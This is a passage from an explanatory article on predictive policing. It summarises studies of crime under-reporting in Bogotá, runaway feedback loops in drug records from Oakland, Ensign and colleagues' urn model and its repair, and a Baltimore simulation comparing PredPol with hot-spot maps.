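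Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested how those gaps affect a forecast in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. Police records omit unreported crimes, so the researchers simulated a city in which they knew about every crime. They modelled it on Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce runs one of the few surveys that measure crime reporting by district. (Akpinar and Chouldechova later wrote the study of under-reported inputs to risk models with Lipton.)

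### From a survey to six years of crime

Twice a year, the chamber asks about 10,000 randomly chosen residents of Bogotá's 19 urban districts whether they have been victims of a crime and, if so, whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims ranged from 5 percent in Suba to 18 percent in Usaquén. The share of victims who reported the crime (the reporting probability) ranged from 13 percent, also in Usaquén, to 33 percent in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

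Akpinar and colleagues generated crimes with a self-exciting point process, a type of model that PredPol also used and that has its roots in the study of earthquakes. It treats some crimes as background events and others as aftershocks, as when a burglar returns to the same street. The expected rate of crime at place (*x*, *y*) and time *t* is

λ(*x*, *y*, *t*) = μ(*x*, *y*) + Σ *g*(*t* − *t*<sub>*k*</sub>, *x* − *x*<sub>*k*</sub>, *y* − *y*<sub>*k*</sub>)

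where μ is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier crimes *k*. The function *g* is the extra risk that each earlier crime adds, which fades with time and distance.

This process produced a large pool of candidate crimes, which the researchers reduced in two steps. They first deleted crimes at random until each district had the number implied by its population and its share of victims. They treated the remaining crimes as the true crimes, then kept each one with its district's reporting probability to get the reported crimes. To save computing time, they divided all populations by 40. Over six simulated years, Usaquén should then have about 27,100 true crimes and 3,500 reported ones. Kennedy, which has twice as many people, should have about 42,400 and 11,900, or 1.6 times as many true crimes but 3.4 times as many reports.

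The simulation ran for 2,190 days. Akpinar and colleagues discarded the first 500 days to let the process settle, fitted their models to the next 1,500 and tested them on 189 more. On each test day, a model forecast the crime in every one-kilometre square of the city, and the 50 squares with the highest forecasts, about 5.7 percent of the city's area, became that day's hot spots. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 50 times with new random crimes.

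The researchers fitted one model to all the crimes and another to only the reported ones. Both models had nearly the same form as the process that generated the crimes. This is a best case for the software, so any large difference between the two forecasts must come from the missing reports.

### Too few hot spots in Usaquén, too many in Kennedy

The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model trained on victims' reports predicted, on average, only 20.4 percent of the right number in Usaquén and 126.1 percent in Kennedy, where it predicted 3.3 extra hot spots a day. It predicted roughly the right number in Tunjuelito, where the reporting probability of 23 percent is close to the district average of 22.7.

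Usaquén's victims report crimes a little over half as often as the average, but it lost four-fifths of its hot spots, more than its reporting probability alone would suggest. The likely reason is that the list is cut off at 50 squares, so a small drop in a square's forecast can remove it from the list entirely.

The researchers also checked how much crime a square needed before the model chose it. For each district and day, they recorded the lowest true crime rate among the chosen squares. When the model learned from all crimes, this minimum was about 0.5 expected crimes a day in every district that regularly had hot spots. When it learned from reports, the minimum varied widely:

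| District | Residents who were victims | Victims who reported | Reporting victims per 100 residents | Lowest true crime rate in a chosen square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 4.5 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6 | 0.27 |

A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. The model never chose more than 73 percent of the squares in Kennedy, so the figure for Kennedy is not simply the result of choosing every square there.

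The worse-off district is harder to identify here than with heating inspections, because tenants usually want an inspector to come, while extra patrols can bring protection, unwanted stops or both. Akpinar and colleagues therefore treat errors in both directions as harmful, with Usaquén under-served and Kennedy over-policed.

The errors also did not correspond to the districts' wealth. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts, and Kennedy is mostly working class and poor. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also reports less than average, at 17 percent. In the New York studies, by contrast, richer areas tended to report more. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's reporting probability is low partly because it has a lot of burglary and theft, and people are less likely to report crimes they consider minor. A city that assumed its poorest districts were under-reporting could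 therefore correct its forecasts in the wrong direction.

Akpinar and colleagues found similar errors when they used a moving average instead of the earthquake-style model. The moving average forecasts each square's crime from its own past daily counts. Both methods add up past crimes in or near a square, giving exponentially less weight to older ones. If only a fifth of a square's crimes are on file, either forecast will be roughly a fifth of what it should be.

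### Dividing by the reporting probability

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts with the inverse-probability weighting that closed the gap between North and South. They divided each square's forecast by its district's reporting probability and picked the top 50 again. This brought the number of hot spots per district close to the correct number, but in some districts the model still selected the wrong squares. In Usaquén, it now selected squares with visibly less crime than the model trained on all crimes did. In Engativá, the minimum crime rate for a hot spot was further from the correct one than before the correction.

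This happens because the correction multiplies every forecast in a district by the same number, so it can't change the order of the squares within that district. Suppose one square in Usaquén has 20 crimes and another has 10. With a reporting probability of 13 percent, they produce 2.6 and 1.3 reports on average, but the quieter square has about a one-in-six chance of producing more reports than the busier one. The correction amplifies this error by counting each report in Usaquén as 7.7 crimes, so a quiet square with a few more reports than usual can easily end up among the top 50.

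Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need a reporting probability for every square, which would take separate surveys in hundreds of tiny areas. Even that might not be enough, because all squares in a district already have the same reporting probability in their simulation, and chance differences in which crimes people report make the forecasts wrong.

They also knew the districts' reporting probabilities exactly, which no police department does. If the chamber spread its 10,000 interviews evenly over the districts, about 95 of those interviewed in Usaquén had been victims, and 12 of them had reported the crime. With so few victims, the true reporting probability could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 21 percent, and the right multiplier from about 5 to 14. The survey also records where victims live rather than where the crime happened, so a robbery downtown may count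 towards a suburb's figures.

A department could instead show officers the reporting probabilities and let them make the adjustment. De Martini and colleagues (2025) registered an experiment, *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, to test whether senior Colombian officers would do this. The officers see reported crimes and reporting probabilities for two imaginary neighbourhoods, and earn more if they send a patrol to the one with more crime. Some also get advice from an algorithm that either adjusts for reporting or ignores it. The registration contains no results.

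### Models that estimate unreported crime

Newer models try to build the correction into the forecast. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, trained a neural network with two parts. One part predicts the true number of crimes in a census tract from past crimes and people's movements. The other predicts the probability that a crime is reported from social statistics (for property crime, the poverty and unemployment rates). In training, the network multiplies the two predictions and compares the result with the number of recorded crimes. To forecast, it uses only the predicted true number.

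As with New York's street trees, the number of reported incidents alone cannot show how many went unreported. The network can separate true crime from the reporting probability only because Wu and Frias-Martinez decided in advance which statistics affect reporting and which affect crime. If poverty affects the amount of property crime as well as reporting, the network may attribute a difference in crime to a difference in reporting.

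They compared the network with a version that ignored under-reporting, using data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. The network reduced unfairness between racial and ethnic groups by more than 5 percent in 69 percent of the comparisons for property crime and 85 percent for violent crime, but its accuracy fell in seven of eight tests. These tests, like the one for the New York flood model, scored it only against what people had reported.

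Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025) revisited the Bogotá simulation in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*. With the settings they list, each crime sets off about 0.94 others on average. When they fitted the usual model to reported crimes, its estimates implied only about 0.27. Unreported crimes break up the chains in which one crime sets off another, although some of the difference may come from the earlier step that thinned the candidate crimes to the true ones.

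Their alternative generates artificial crimes, deletes some according to each district's reporting probability, and adjusts its settings until the remaining crimes resemble the reports on file. It identified 8 of the 10 areas with the most reported crime, and an average of 74.8 percent across 27 variations of the simulation. Because the test used reported crime, it does not show whether the method would send more patrols to a place like Usaquén. The method also requires the reporting probabilities in advance.

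*Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events* (Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that estimates those reporting probabilities from police patrols. Each day, the model assigns patrols to at most 10 percent of Bogotá's squares. It counts all the crime police observe there and only the reported crime elsewhere, and comparing the two over time gives a reporting probability for each square. The model also adds a bonus to squares that police have seldom visited, so that it doesn't keep choosing those with the most known crime.

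This would avoid the need for a survey in every square, but only if officers learn of every crime in the squares they visit, which Riascos Villegas and colleagues call a strong assumption. A patrol may see a street fight but miss a burglary that the victim doesn't report. In a test on police records and emergency calls, the model's estimates of the reporting probability were within 0.2 of the correct value in almost all squares. An error of 0.2 is still large, since the reporting probabilities in the 2014 survey range only from 0.13 to 0.33.

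*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues, November 2026) aims more modestly to find places where the reporting looks unusual. It divides Mexico City into 1,058 regions and uses 1.86 million crime records to build a profile of each, including the types of crime, the times and days on which they happened, and how long people took to report them. A neural network finds the 32 regions most similar to each one, and the method then flags the 5 percent of regions whose profiles differ most from those of their counterparts.

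The five regions with the most unusual profiles had 44 to 80 percent of the records expected based on their counterparts. But each had only 32 to 45 records, compared with an average of about 1,760 per region. When so few crimes are spread over 24 hours and seven days, a profile can look unusual by chance. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues present the method as a way to choose places for further investigation, not as evidence of under-reporting, and acknowledge that it may miss problems that similar regions share.

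It could also miss a district like the simulated Usaquén. If victims there report 13 percent of crimes of every type and at every hour, the missing reports don't change the proportions in the profile. The separate comparison of record counts might reveal the shortage if victims in the district's counterparts reported a larger share of crimes.

### Why the gap does not grow

In the Bogotá simulation, the model receives new reports every day, but they would be the same whichever 50 squares it had picked. The researchers generated all six years of crimes and reports without reference to patrols. Usaquén's shortage of hot spots therefore persists, like South's shortage of inspections under the plain rule, but nothing in the simulation can make it worse.

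Akpinar and colleagues expect that a police presence can affect both crime and people's willingness to report it, so real patrols might change the data. If patrols deter crime, reports will fall where patrols are working, and the model may then send patrols elsewhere. The evidence on deterrence is mixed. A trial in Pittsburgh found a 34 percent drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots, but one in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction.

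In *FairSense*, She, Biswas and colleagues (2025) adapted the simulation so that the model's predictions did affect its data. They assumed that police discover 80 to 100 percent of crimes around hot spots and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere, and that the model learns from the crimes police discover. They ran 105 combinations of settings. They measured unfairness as the average percentage difference between districts in how many hot spots they received relative to the correct number. It rose from 0.7 percent at the start to 21.5 percent at the end.

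The discovery rate outside hot spots explained 69 percent of the variation in how much unfairness increased. The more crime the police found in places the model had not chosen, the less the gap grew. She and her colleagues did not check these results against a real city, and they used assumed discovery rates instead of the districts' reporting probabilities. The gap in their simulation therefore grew without any difference between districts in victims' willingness to call the police.

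## Oakland: why patrols keep returning to the same district

In the Bogotá simulation, patrols had no effect on which crimes entered the records. Drug possession is different because it seldom has a victim who calls the police, so officers mostly find it where they look. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes how New York's police moved their enforcement against public marijuana possession from transit stations and tourist areas to public housing in Brooklyn and Queens. The housing police made no such arrests in 1994 and 3,769 in 2003. Arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003. The arrests moved with the officers, though marijuana users may also have moved a little in those years.

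Discovered incidents are those that officers find in a place they were told to patrol, and reported incidents are those that residents tell the police about. If a model is trained on discovered incidents and its forecasts also determine where officers go, the forecasts can produce the records that seem to confirm them.

### Drug records in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) made the criticism that prompted PredPol's reply about its data. Lum and Isaac needed an estimate that did not come from the police to judge the police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics. They used this to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid, where each square had sides of 150 metres.

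The estimated drug users were spread across the city roughly in line with its population. But in 2010, police made about 200 times more drug arrests in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard than elsewhere in the city. Most residents of these neighbourhoods were non-white and had low incomes.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records. The algorithm is similar to the earthquake-style process in the Bogotá study but simpler, because a recorded crime raises the forecast only for its own square.

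For each day of 2011, the algorithm flagged the squares with the highest forecasts. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

In this first result, the algorithm only copied a gap that was already in the records, so there was no feedback loop. To create one, Lum and Isaac ran the year again, added 20 percent to the crimes observed in every square the algorithm had targeted that day, and included the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The ratio between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares rose well above its level in the first run, so the predicted crime became more concentrated in the places the algorithm had already chosen.

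The 20 percent is an assumed increase in the crime that officers find when they spend more time in an area. The simulation also measures the algorithm's confidence, not the number of patrols. If a city patrols a fixed number of squares each day, a higher forecast for a square already on the list makes it harder for a neglected square to get on, but it doesn't send extra officers to the listed square.

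Critics also objected that the estimates place drug crime where users live, although people don't always use drugs at home. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the researchers' reply published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, states that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing. It adds that the second simulation doesn't depend on the estimates. Even if a city began with representative records, the extra crimes that officers found in targeted squares would make the records unrepresentative.

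### "PredPol does not predict drug crime"

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare the police records with the health survey. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company avoided drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). Oakland also did not use PredPol at the time, so the simulation does not show what the software did in any real city.

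The company's description of its practice had exceptions. According to Isaac, a PredPol lobbyist included drug crime in a list of predictable crimes that he sent to San Francisco's police in 2012 or 2013. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), based on leaked forecasts for 38 American police agencies, found that four had used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. MacDonald said that the company advised against this but left the decision to its clients. The police chief of Piscataway, New Jersey, one of the four, didn't recall this advice. But the other 34 agencies did not predict drug crimes, so the objection has some force for them.

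PredPol's side also had evidence from a real trial. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed arrests in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.) Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose that day's boxes was decided at random, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The algorithm used reported crimes to predict burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

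The trial offers some reassurance that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, though the analysts may have been sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods for years. It provides little evidence about feedback, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions. Crimes recorded on both presumably entered the same database, so comparing them can't isolate a feedback loop.

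Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes. More crime occurred in the algorithm's boxes, and arrests per crime were similar or lower, so the difference is not a sign of prejudice. But a model trained on arrests would have received about twice as many records from the places it chose. Brantingham and colleagues thought that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system used arrests or crimes that police enforce at their discretion.

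A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts, because a forecast they ignore can't bias the next one. The Markup (2021) reported that in 11 departments, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there that day. According to records from Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2 percent of the predictions, although the department may not have recorded every response.

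### A patrol as a draw from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied how far the loop goes if officers do follow the forecasts. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, they reduced the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B.

An urn can represent the records, with a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. In this model, the police draw a ball at random each morning and send the officer to the district it stands for, so a district's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. They then put the ball back and, if the officer finds a crime, add another of the same colour.

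Ensign and colleagues made assumptions favourable to the police. They assumed that officers search equally well in both districts, finding crime at its true rate, which is λ<sub>A</sub> in district A and λ<sub>B</sub> in district B. They defined success as matching each district's share of patrols to its share of crime. At first, they also assumed that residents report no crimes.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, each should get half the patrols, but the urn does not tend towards an even split. When A has 70 percent of the records, it gets 70 percent of the visits and, on average, 70 percent of the new records, so its expected share stays at 70 percent. If this urn, known as a Pólya urn, starts with *n*<sub>A</sub> red and *n*<sub>B</sub> black balls, A's eventual share of patrols is a random draw from the distribution Beta(*n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>). The crime rate affects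 how quickly the balls accumulate but does not change this distribution.

With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so two identical cities might end up with 50/50 and 95/5 splits. With two red balls and one black, A's final share averages two-thirds, and A has a 75 percent chance of getting more than half the patrols. When the starting records are large, luck matters much less, and those records almost entirely determine the final split.

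Oakland's drug records illustrate the second case. Ensign and colleagues compared the region with the most recorded incidents (Top1, with 609) to a randomly chosen region (Random, with 7). Even if drug use were equally common in both, the urn would send about 99 percent of patrols to Top1 indefinitely. The gap would not grow, but more data would not correct it.

Feedback loops can also form without a biased history. In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) scattered artificial crimes completely at random over 1,600 squares and ran a PredPol-type model on them for 40 days. The model created feedback loops even though crime differed between squares only by chance.

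### When 10 percent against 11 is enough

Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B finds one 11 percent of the time. B should receive 11/21, or 52.4 percent, of the patrols.

If both districts start with the same number of records, they get equal numbers of visits, and B produces 52.4 percent of the new records, which is the correct share. But once B has 52.4 percent of all the records, it also gets 52.4 percent of the visits and produces 54.8 percent of the new records. At 54.8 percent of all the records, it produces 57.1 percent of the new ones. The urn counts the same small difference in crime repeatedly, much as the second allocation rule did with the difference in complaints between North and South.

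In general, the chance that the next new record comes from A is

*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>)

A's share of the records can hold steady only when this chance equals the share itself. If *x* is A's share, that requires

(λ<sub>B</sub> − λ<sub>A</sub>)*x*(*x* − 1) = 0

When the crime rates differ, the only solutions are *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, so one district must end up with all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem by the mathematician Henrik Renlund to prove that this is always the district with more crime, however small the difference and whatever the starting records.

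The proof concerns the infinitely long run, and with rates this close, patrols shift toward B extremely slowly. If one ignores chance, the ratio of B's records to A's grows only as the 0.1 power of A's records. For B to go from half the patrols to 90 percent, that ratio has to reach 9, which means A must accumulate 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, times its original number of records, more than any police department will ever collect. The 10-against-11 example is best read as proof that the urn doesn't stop at the right answer, rather than as a forecast for a real city.

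The loop moves much faster if the model forgets. PredPol gives older crimes less weight and trains on a limited window, so Ensign and colleagues imitated this by removing each ball from the urn with a probability of 1 percent per day. They simulated Top1 against Top2, the region with the second-most incidents (379). From the drug-use estimates, they put the true rates at 3.69 incidents per day in Top1 and 2.82 in Top2. The correct share for Top1 is therefore

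3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82) = 56.7 percent

In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to Top1. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting, but the change must have been much slower. In a rough calculation that ignores chance, Top1's share rises from 61.6 percent, its share of the original records, to only about 70 percent after 1,000 days.

The rule that turns records into patrols also matters. The urn allocates patrols in proportion to records, while PredPol's usual method picks the top-ranked squares. With two districts, one officer and a strict ranking, a district with 609 records would get every patrol from the first day, even if the other had 608. Nobody would visit the second district to find out whether it had overtaken the first.

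A simulation by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) shows the difference between rules. In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), FRA defines feedback as "runaway" when it leads to a winner-takes-all result, with police going to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the simulated districts had equal crime but unequal historical records. A simple probabilistic model kept the initial imbalance, as the urn would, whereas a machine-learning model sent all the police to one district after 40 weeks.

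### Adding reports from residents

Most police databases contain both incidents that officers discover and incidents that residents report, and residents can report incidents even if no officer visits their district. Ensign and colleagues therefore gave discovered incidents a weight *w*<sub>d</sub> and reported ones a weight *w*<sub>r</sub>, which add up to 1. In a given district, a visiting officer discovers incidents at rate *d*, and residents report them at rate *r*.

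If A gets a share *x* of the patrols, the average additions to the records per day are

A: *w*<sub>d</sub>*d*<sub>A</sub>*x* + *w*<sub>r</sub>*r*<sub>A</sub>

B: *w*<sub>d</sub>*d*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *x*) + *w*<sub>r</sub>*r*<sub>B</sub>

Only the first term on each line depends on where the patrols go. The share stops moving when A's fraction of the new records equals *x*. Setting the two equal gives a quadratic equation:

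*w*<sub>d</sub>(*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)*x*² + [*w*<sub>r</sub>(*r*<sub>A</sub> + *r*<sub>B</sub>) − *w*<sub>d</sub>(*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)]*x* − *w*<sub>r</sub>*r*<sub>A</sub> = 0

For Top1 and Top2, Ensign and colleagues used equal weights and assumed that residents report incidents at the true rates, as officers discover them. The equation becomes

0.87*x*² + 5.64*x* − 3.69 = 0

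and its only solution between 0 and 1 is *x* = 0.599. Top1 ends up with 59.9 percent of the patrols instead of 56.7.

This is still the wrong answer, and more data won't improve it, but it is far below 100 percent. Ensign and colleagues also offer a shortcut formula for the final share, which gives 65.4 percent with these numbers and so makes the problem look worse than the equation does.

How wrong the final share is depends on the weights. Solving the same equation for other values gives Top1's eventual share of patrols:

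| Weight on discovered incidents | Top1 against Top2 | Top1 against Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 1 (discoveries only) | 100% | 100% |

The first row shows the correct shares. Even a weight of 0.1 on reports keeps the patrols from all going to one region.

Reports can also undo much of an inherited gap. Top1 starts with 98.9 percent of the records it shares with Random, and at equal weights that share would eventually fall to 65.9 percent in the urn model. A city that starts with badly skewed records could therefore see the gap between its regions shrink even while the feedback loop operates, as long as the reports are accurate, which is hard to expect for drug possession.

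### Throwing away some of what officers find

Ensign and colleagues propose a repair for the version that uses only discovered incidents. After an officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball from the urn and record the crime only if that ball is the other district's colour.

Suppose A gets 90 percent of the patrols, although both districts have the same crime rate and the officer finds one crime in every ten visits to either. In 1,000 days, the officer visits A 900 times and finds 90 crimes, and visits B 100 times and finds 10. The second draw keeps 10 percent of A's crimes and 90 percent of B's, which leaves 9 from each, so the records now correctly reflect the equal crime rates.

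It works because the two probabilities balance. If A's current share of the urn is *p*, the chance of adding a ball for each district is

A: *p* × λ<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *p*)

B: (1 − *p*) × λ<sub>B</sub> × *p*

Both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ<sub>A</sub> to λ<sub>B</sub> regardless of how patrols are currently split. As these balls accumulate, the urn's contents approach the same ratio. Ensign and colleagues note that the police could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, which is again inverse-probability weighting.

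The repair discards a lot of data. In the example, the police keep 18 of 100 discovered crimes. If A received 99 percent of the patrols, they would keep about 2 in 100, and the estimate for B would depend on whether the officer found anything in ten visits. The repair removes the systematic error, but the estimate is noisy when the starting records are very uneven.

When the data include both reported and discovered incidents, the police should filter only the discovered ones, because reports do not depend on patrols in this model. Ensign and colleagues also count reports from the district without a patrol at full weight, to make up for the discovered incidents missing there.

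In the urn simulations with Oakland's numbers, the repaired version appeared to settle at the correct 56.7 and 61.0 percent, both with discovered incidents alone and with the mixture. Ensign and colleagues then tried the repair on PredPol's algorithm. Each day, they trained it on the previous 180 days of incidents and sent police to one of two regions, chosen with probability proportional to its forecasts. They simulated a year of this 300 times.

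Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not approach the correct value. Adding reported incidents did not fix this. With the filter, the shares still fluctuated considerably, but around the correct value. The filter changes only the software's input data, so a police department could use it without access to the vendor's code.

To use the filter, however, a department would have to give every district some known chance of a patrol, as the simulated police did by choosing districts by lottery. If a department always patrols the top 50 squares, officers never visit the rest, so there is nothing from those places to filter. The Markup's evidence from Plainfield suggests another difficulty. If officers don't go where the software recommends, a filter based on its recommendations will use the wrong probabilities.

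### When the reports are skewed too

The repair recovers the true crime rates only if reported and discovered incidents both reflect those rates. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and acknowledge considerable evidence against it. They write that without it, "the solutions might not continue to work".

To see why, suppose that residents of Top2 report only half as many incidents as the true rate implies, so *r* falls from 2.82 to 1.41, while residents of Top1 still report at the true rate. A model that used only reports would give Top1

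3.69 / (3.69 + 1.41) = 72.4 percent

of the patrols instead of 56.7. With equal weights on reports and discoveries and no repair, the quadratic gives 75.5 percent. The filter can't correct the skewed reports, because it discards only discovered incidents. A twofold difference in reporting isn't extreme, since some of Bogotá's districts differed by more than that.

A department that ignored reports and trained only on filtered discoveries would depend entirely on officers being equally good at finding crime everywhere. If officers searched more people in Top1 and so found twice as much crime per visit there, the filter would treat this as a true difference in crime and settle at the same 72.4 percent. The filter corrects for how often officers visit a place, but not for what they do when they arrive. This is a serious limitation for drug possession, where a search often creates the record.

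The urn model also assumes that crime rates stay constant. In real records they change, and *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used Baltimore data, found that such changes could interrupt or reverse the growth of a gap.

Ensign and colleagues modeled only two districts and one officer, and they expected technical difficulties with many districts, where each has only a small chance of a patrol. In *Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), the same team studied *k* officers in *d* districts and changed the goal from proportional patrols to missing as few crimes as possible. They assumed each officer can catch one crime a day.

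Police can't count the crimes they miss, but they can tell whether a new allocation of officers reduces them by counting the officers who find nothing to do. Suppose three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, the police send 1, 3 and 0 officers, and each officer can catch one crime. They catch 2 crimes and miss 5, and 2 officers stand idle. The difference between missed crimes and idle officers is 3, which is the 7 crimes minus the 4 officers. It would be 3 however the police allocated those officers, so any reallocation that leaves fewer officers idle reduces missed crimes by the same number.

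This lets the team use existing learning methods with a guaranteed limit on their errors. Over *T* days, the number of extra crimes missed, compared with the best fixed allocation, grows at most in proportion to *kd*√(*kT*). Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average daily excess shrinks towards zero. If residents report every crime, the guarantee improves to *kd*√(*T* log *k*). The team did not determine the best possible guarantee when residents report only a fixed, unknown fraction of crimes, as is the case for most police departments.

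## Baltimore: three patrol models retrained for 300 days

The urn model used for Oakland has one officer, two districts and constant crime rates. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues dropped all three simplifications and retrained patrol models every day on crime records from the whole of Baltimore. They also compared PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever a map shows the most crime. The comparison is useful because a department that gives up its software still has to decide where to patrol, and according to the National Academies, many of the early predictive programmes have ended or changed their design.

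### From one day's patrols to the next day's forecast

The simulation uses 207,447 records from Baltimore's open-data site. (The journal article dates them to 2019–2020 and an earlier version to 2019–2022, although the models were also trained on crimes from 2018.) Semsar and colleagues treated these records as all the crime that happened, then hid some of them from the models.

One model uses the PredPol formula that Lum and Isaac ran on Oakland's records, but applies it to whole neighbourhoods instead of small squares. The simulation turns the model's forecasts into probabilities and uses them to assign officers to neighbourhoods at random. The other two models represent hot spots policing and use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on the map at each recorded crime and adds up the bumps. One covers the past month and the other the past year, and within each period old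 crimes count as much as new ones.

On the first day, 1 January 2019, each model learns from the earlier crimes as if police had detected every one. It places its officers, and the simulation then goes through the crimes that really occurred that day. If *k* officers are in the neighbourhood, the chance that they detect a crime is

1 − (1 − 0.5)<sup>*k*</sup>

The probability of detecting a crime is zero with no officers, 50 percent with one and 75 percent with two. The detected crimes join the record, and the model uses the longer record to place officers the next day. In half of the settings, residents also report each crime with a probability of 40 percent, wherever it happens.

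Suppose two neighbourhoods each have ten crimes in a day, and the first gets two officers while the second gets none. Without reports, an average of 7.5 crimes from the first neighbourhood enter the record and none from the second. With reports, and counting each crime once, the averages are 8.5 and 4. The next forecast therefore uses a record that shows about twice as many crimes in the first neighbourhood. Sending more officers there can't raise the ratio above 10 to 4, because reports from the second neighbourhood still add an average of four crimes.

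Semsar and colleagues tested eight settings, one for each combination of 40 or 400 officers, reports or no reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each setting 20 times, for 300 days each time, and averaged the results.

### PredPol's lead

Accuracy was the share of all crimes that officers detected. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead was 13 percentage points over the one-month map but 1.3 points over the one-year map. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings.

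The researchers measured a racial gap rather than the equity gap itself. The racial gap is the difference between Black and white neighbourhoods in the average share of officers they receive. A neighbourhood counts as Black if Black residents are its largest group. PredPol had the smallest racial gap in five of the eight settings. Across a wider set of runs with different reporting probabilities, its gap was about 12 percent smaller than that of the older one-year map and 5 percent smaller than that of the older one-month map. PredPol did not come close to removing the gap.

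A second version of the racial gap uses the ratio of each neighbourhood's share of officers to its share of crime. PredPol did best on this measure in six settings. This version is harder to interpret because, on days when a neighbourhood has no crime, the ratio depends on a small constant that the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero.

Semsar and colleagues measured the gap between individual neighbourhoods with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same number of officers and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood has them all. They also calculated it for officers relative to crime. By both measures, PredPol had the smallest gap in six of the eight settings and the one-year map had the smallest in the other two. The one-month map had the largest gap in all eight.

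Models with smaller neighbourhood gaps were also more accurate, with an almost perfect correlation (−0.98 for the number of officers). Semsar and colleagues take this as evidence that fairness need not reduce accuracy. But their detection formula makes some of this correlation inevitable. In the example with ten crimes in each neighbourhood, two officers in the same place detect 7.5 crimes on average, while one in each place detects 10 in total. A model that spreads its officers out will therefore score well even if its forecasts are mediocre, and part of PredPol's lead may come from this. Among runs with the same model, number of officers and type of crime, the correlation was weaker (−0.61) and varied a lot.

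### Which gaps grew, and how fast

PredPol started from a better position, but its gaps grew in more settings than those of the hot spots maps:

| Settings, out of eight, in which the gap grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbourhoods (both versions) | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial, officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial, share of officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

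Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing amplifies bias faster than hot spots policing and could become the less fair method in the long run. The comparison with the one-year map supports this conclusion well. In the wider set of runs, neighbourhood gaps changed about twice as fast under PredPol as under that map.

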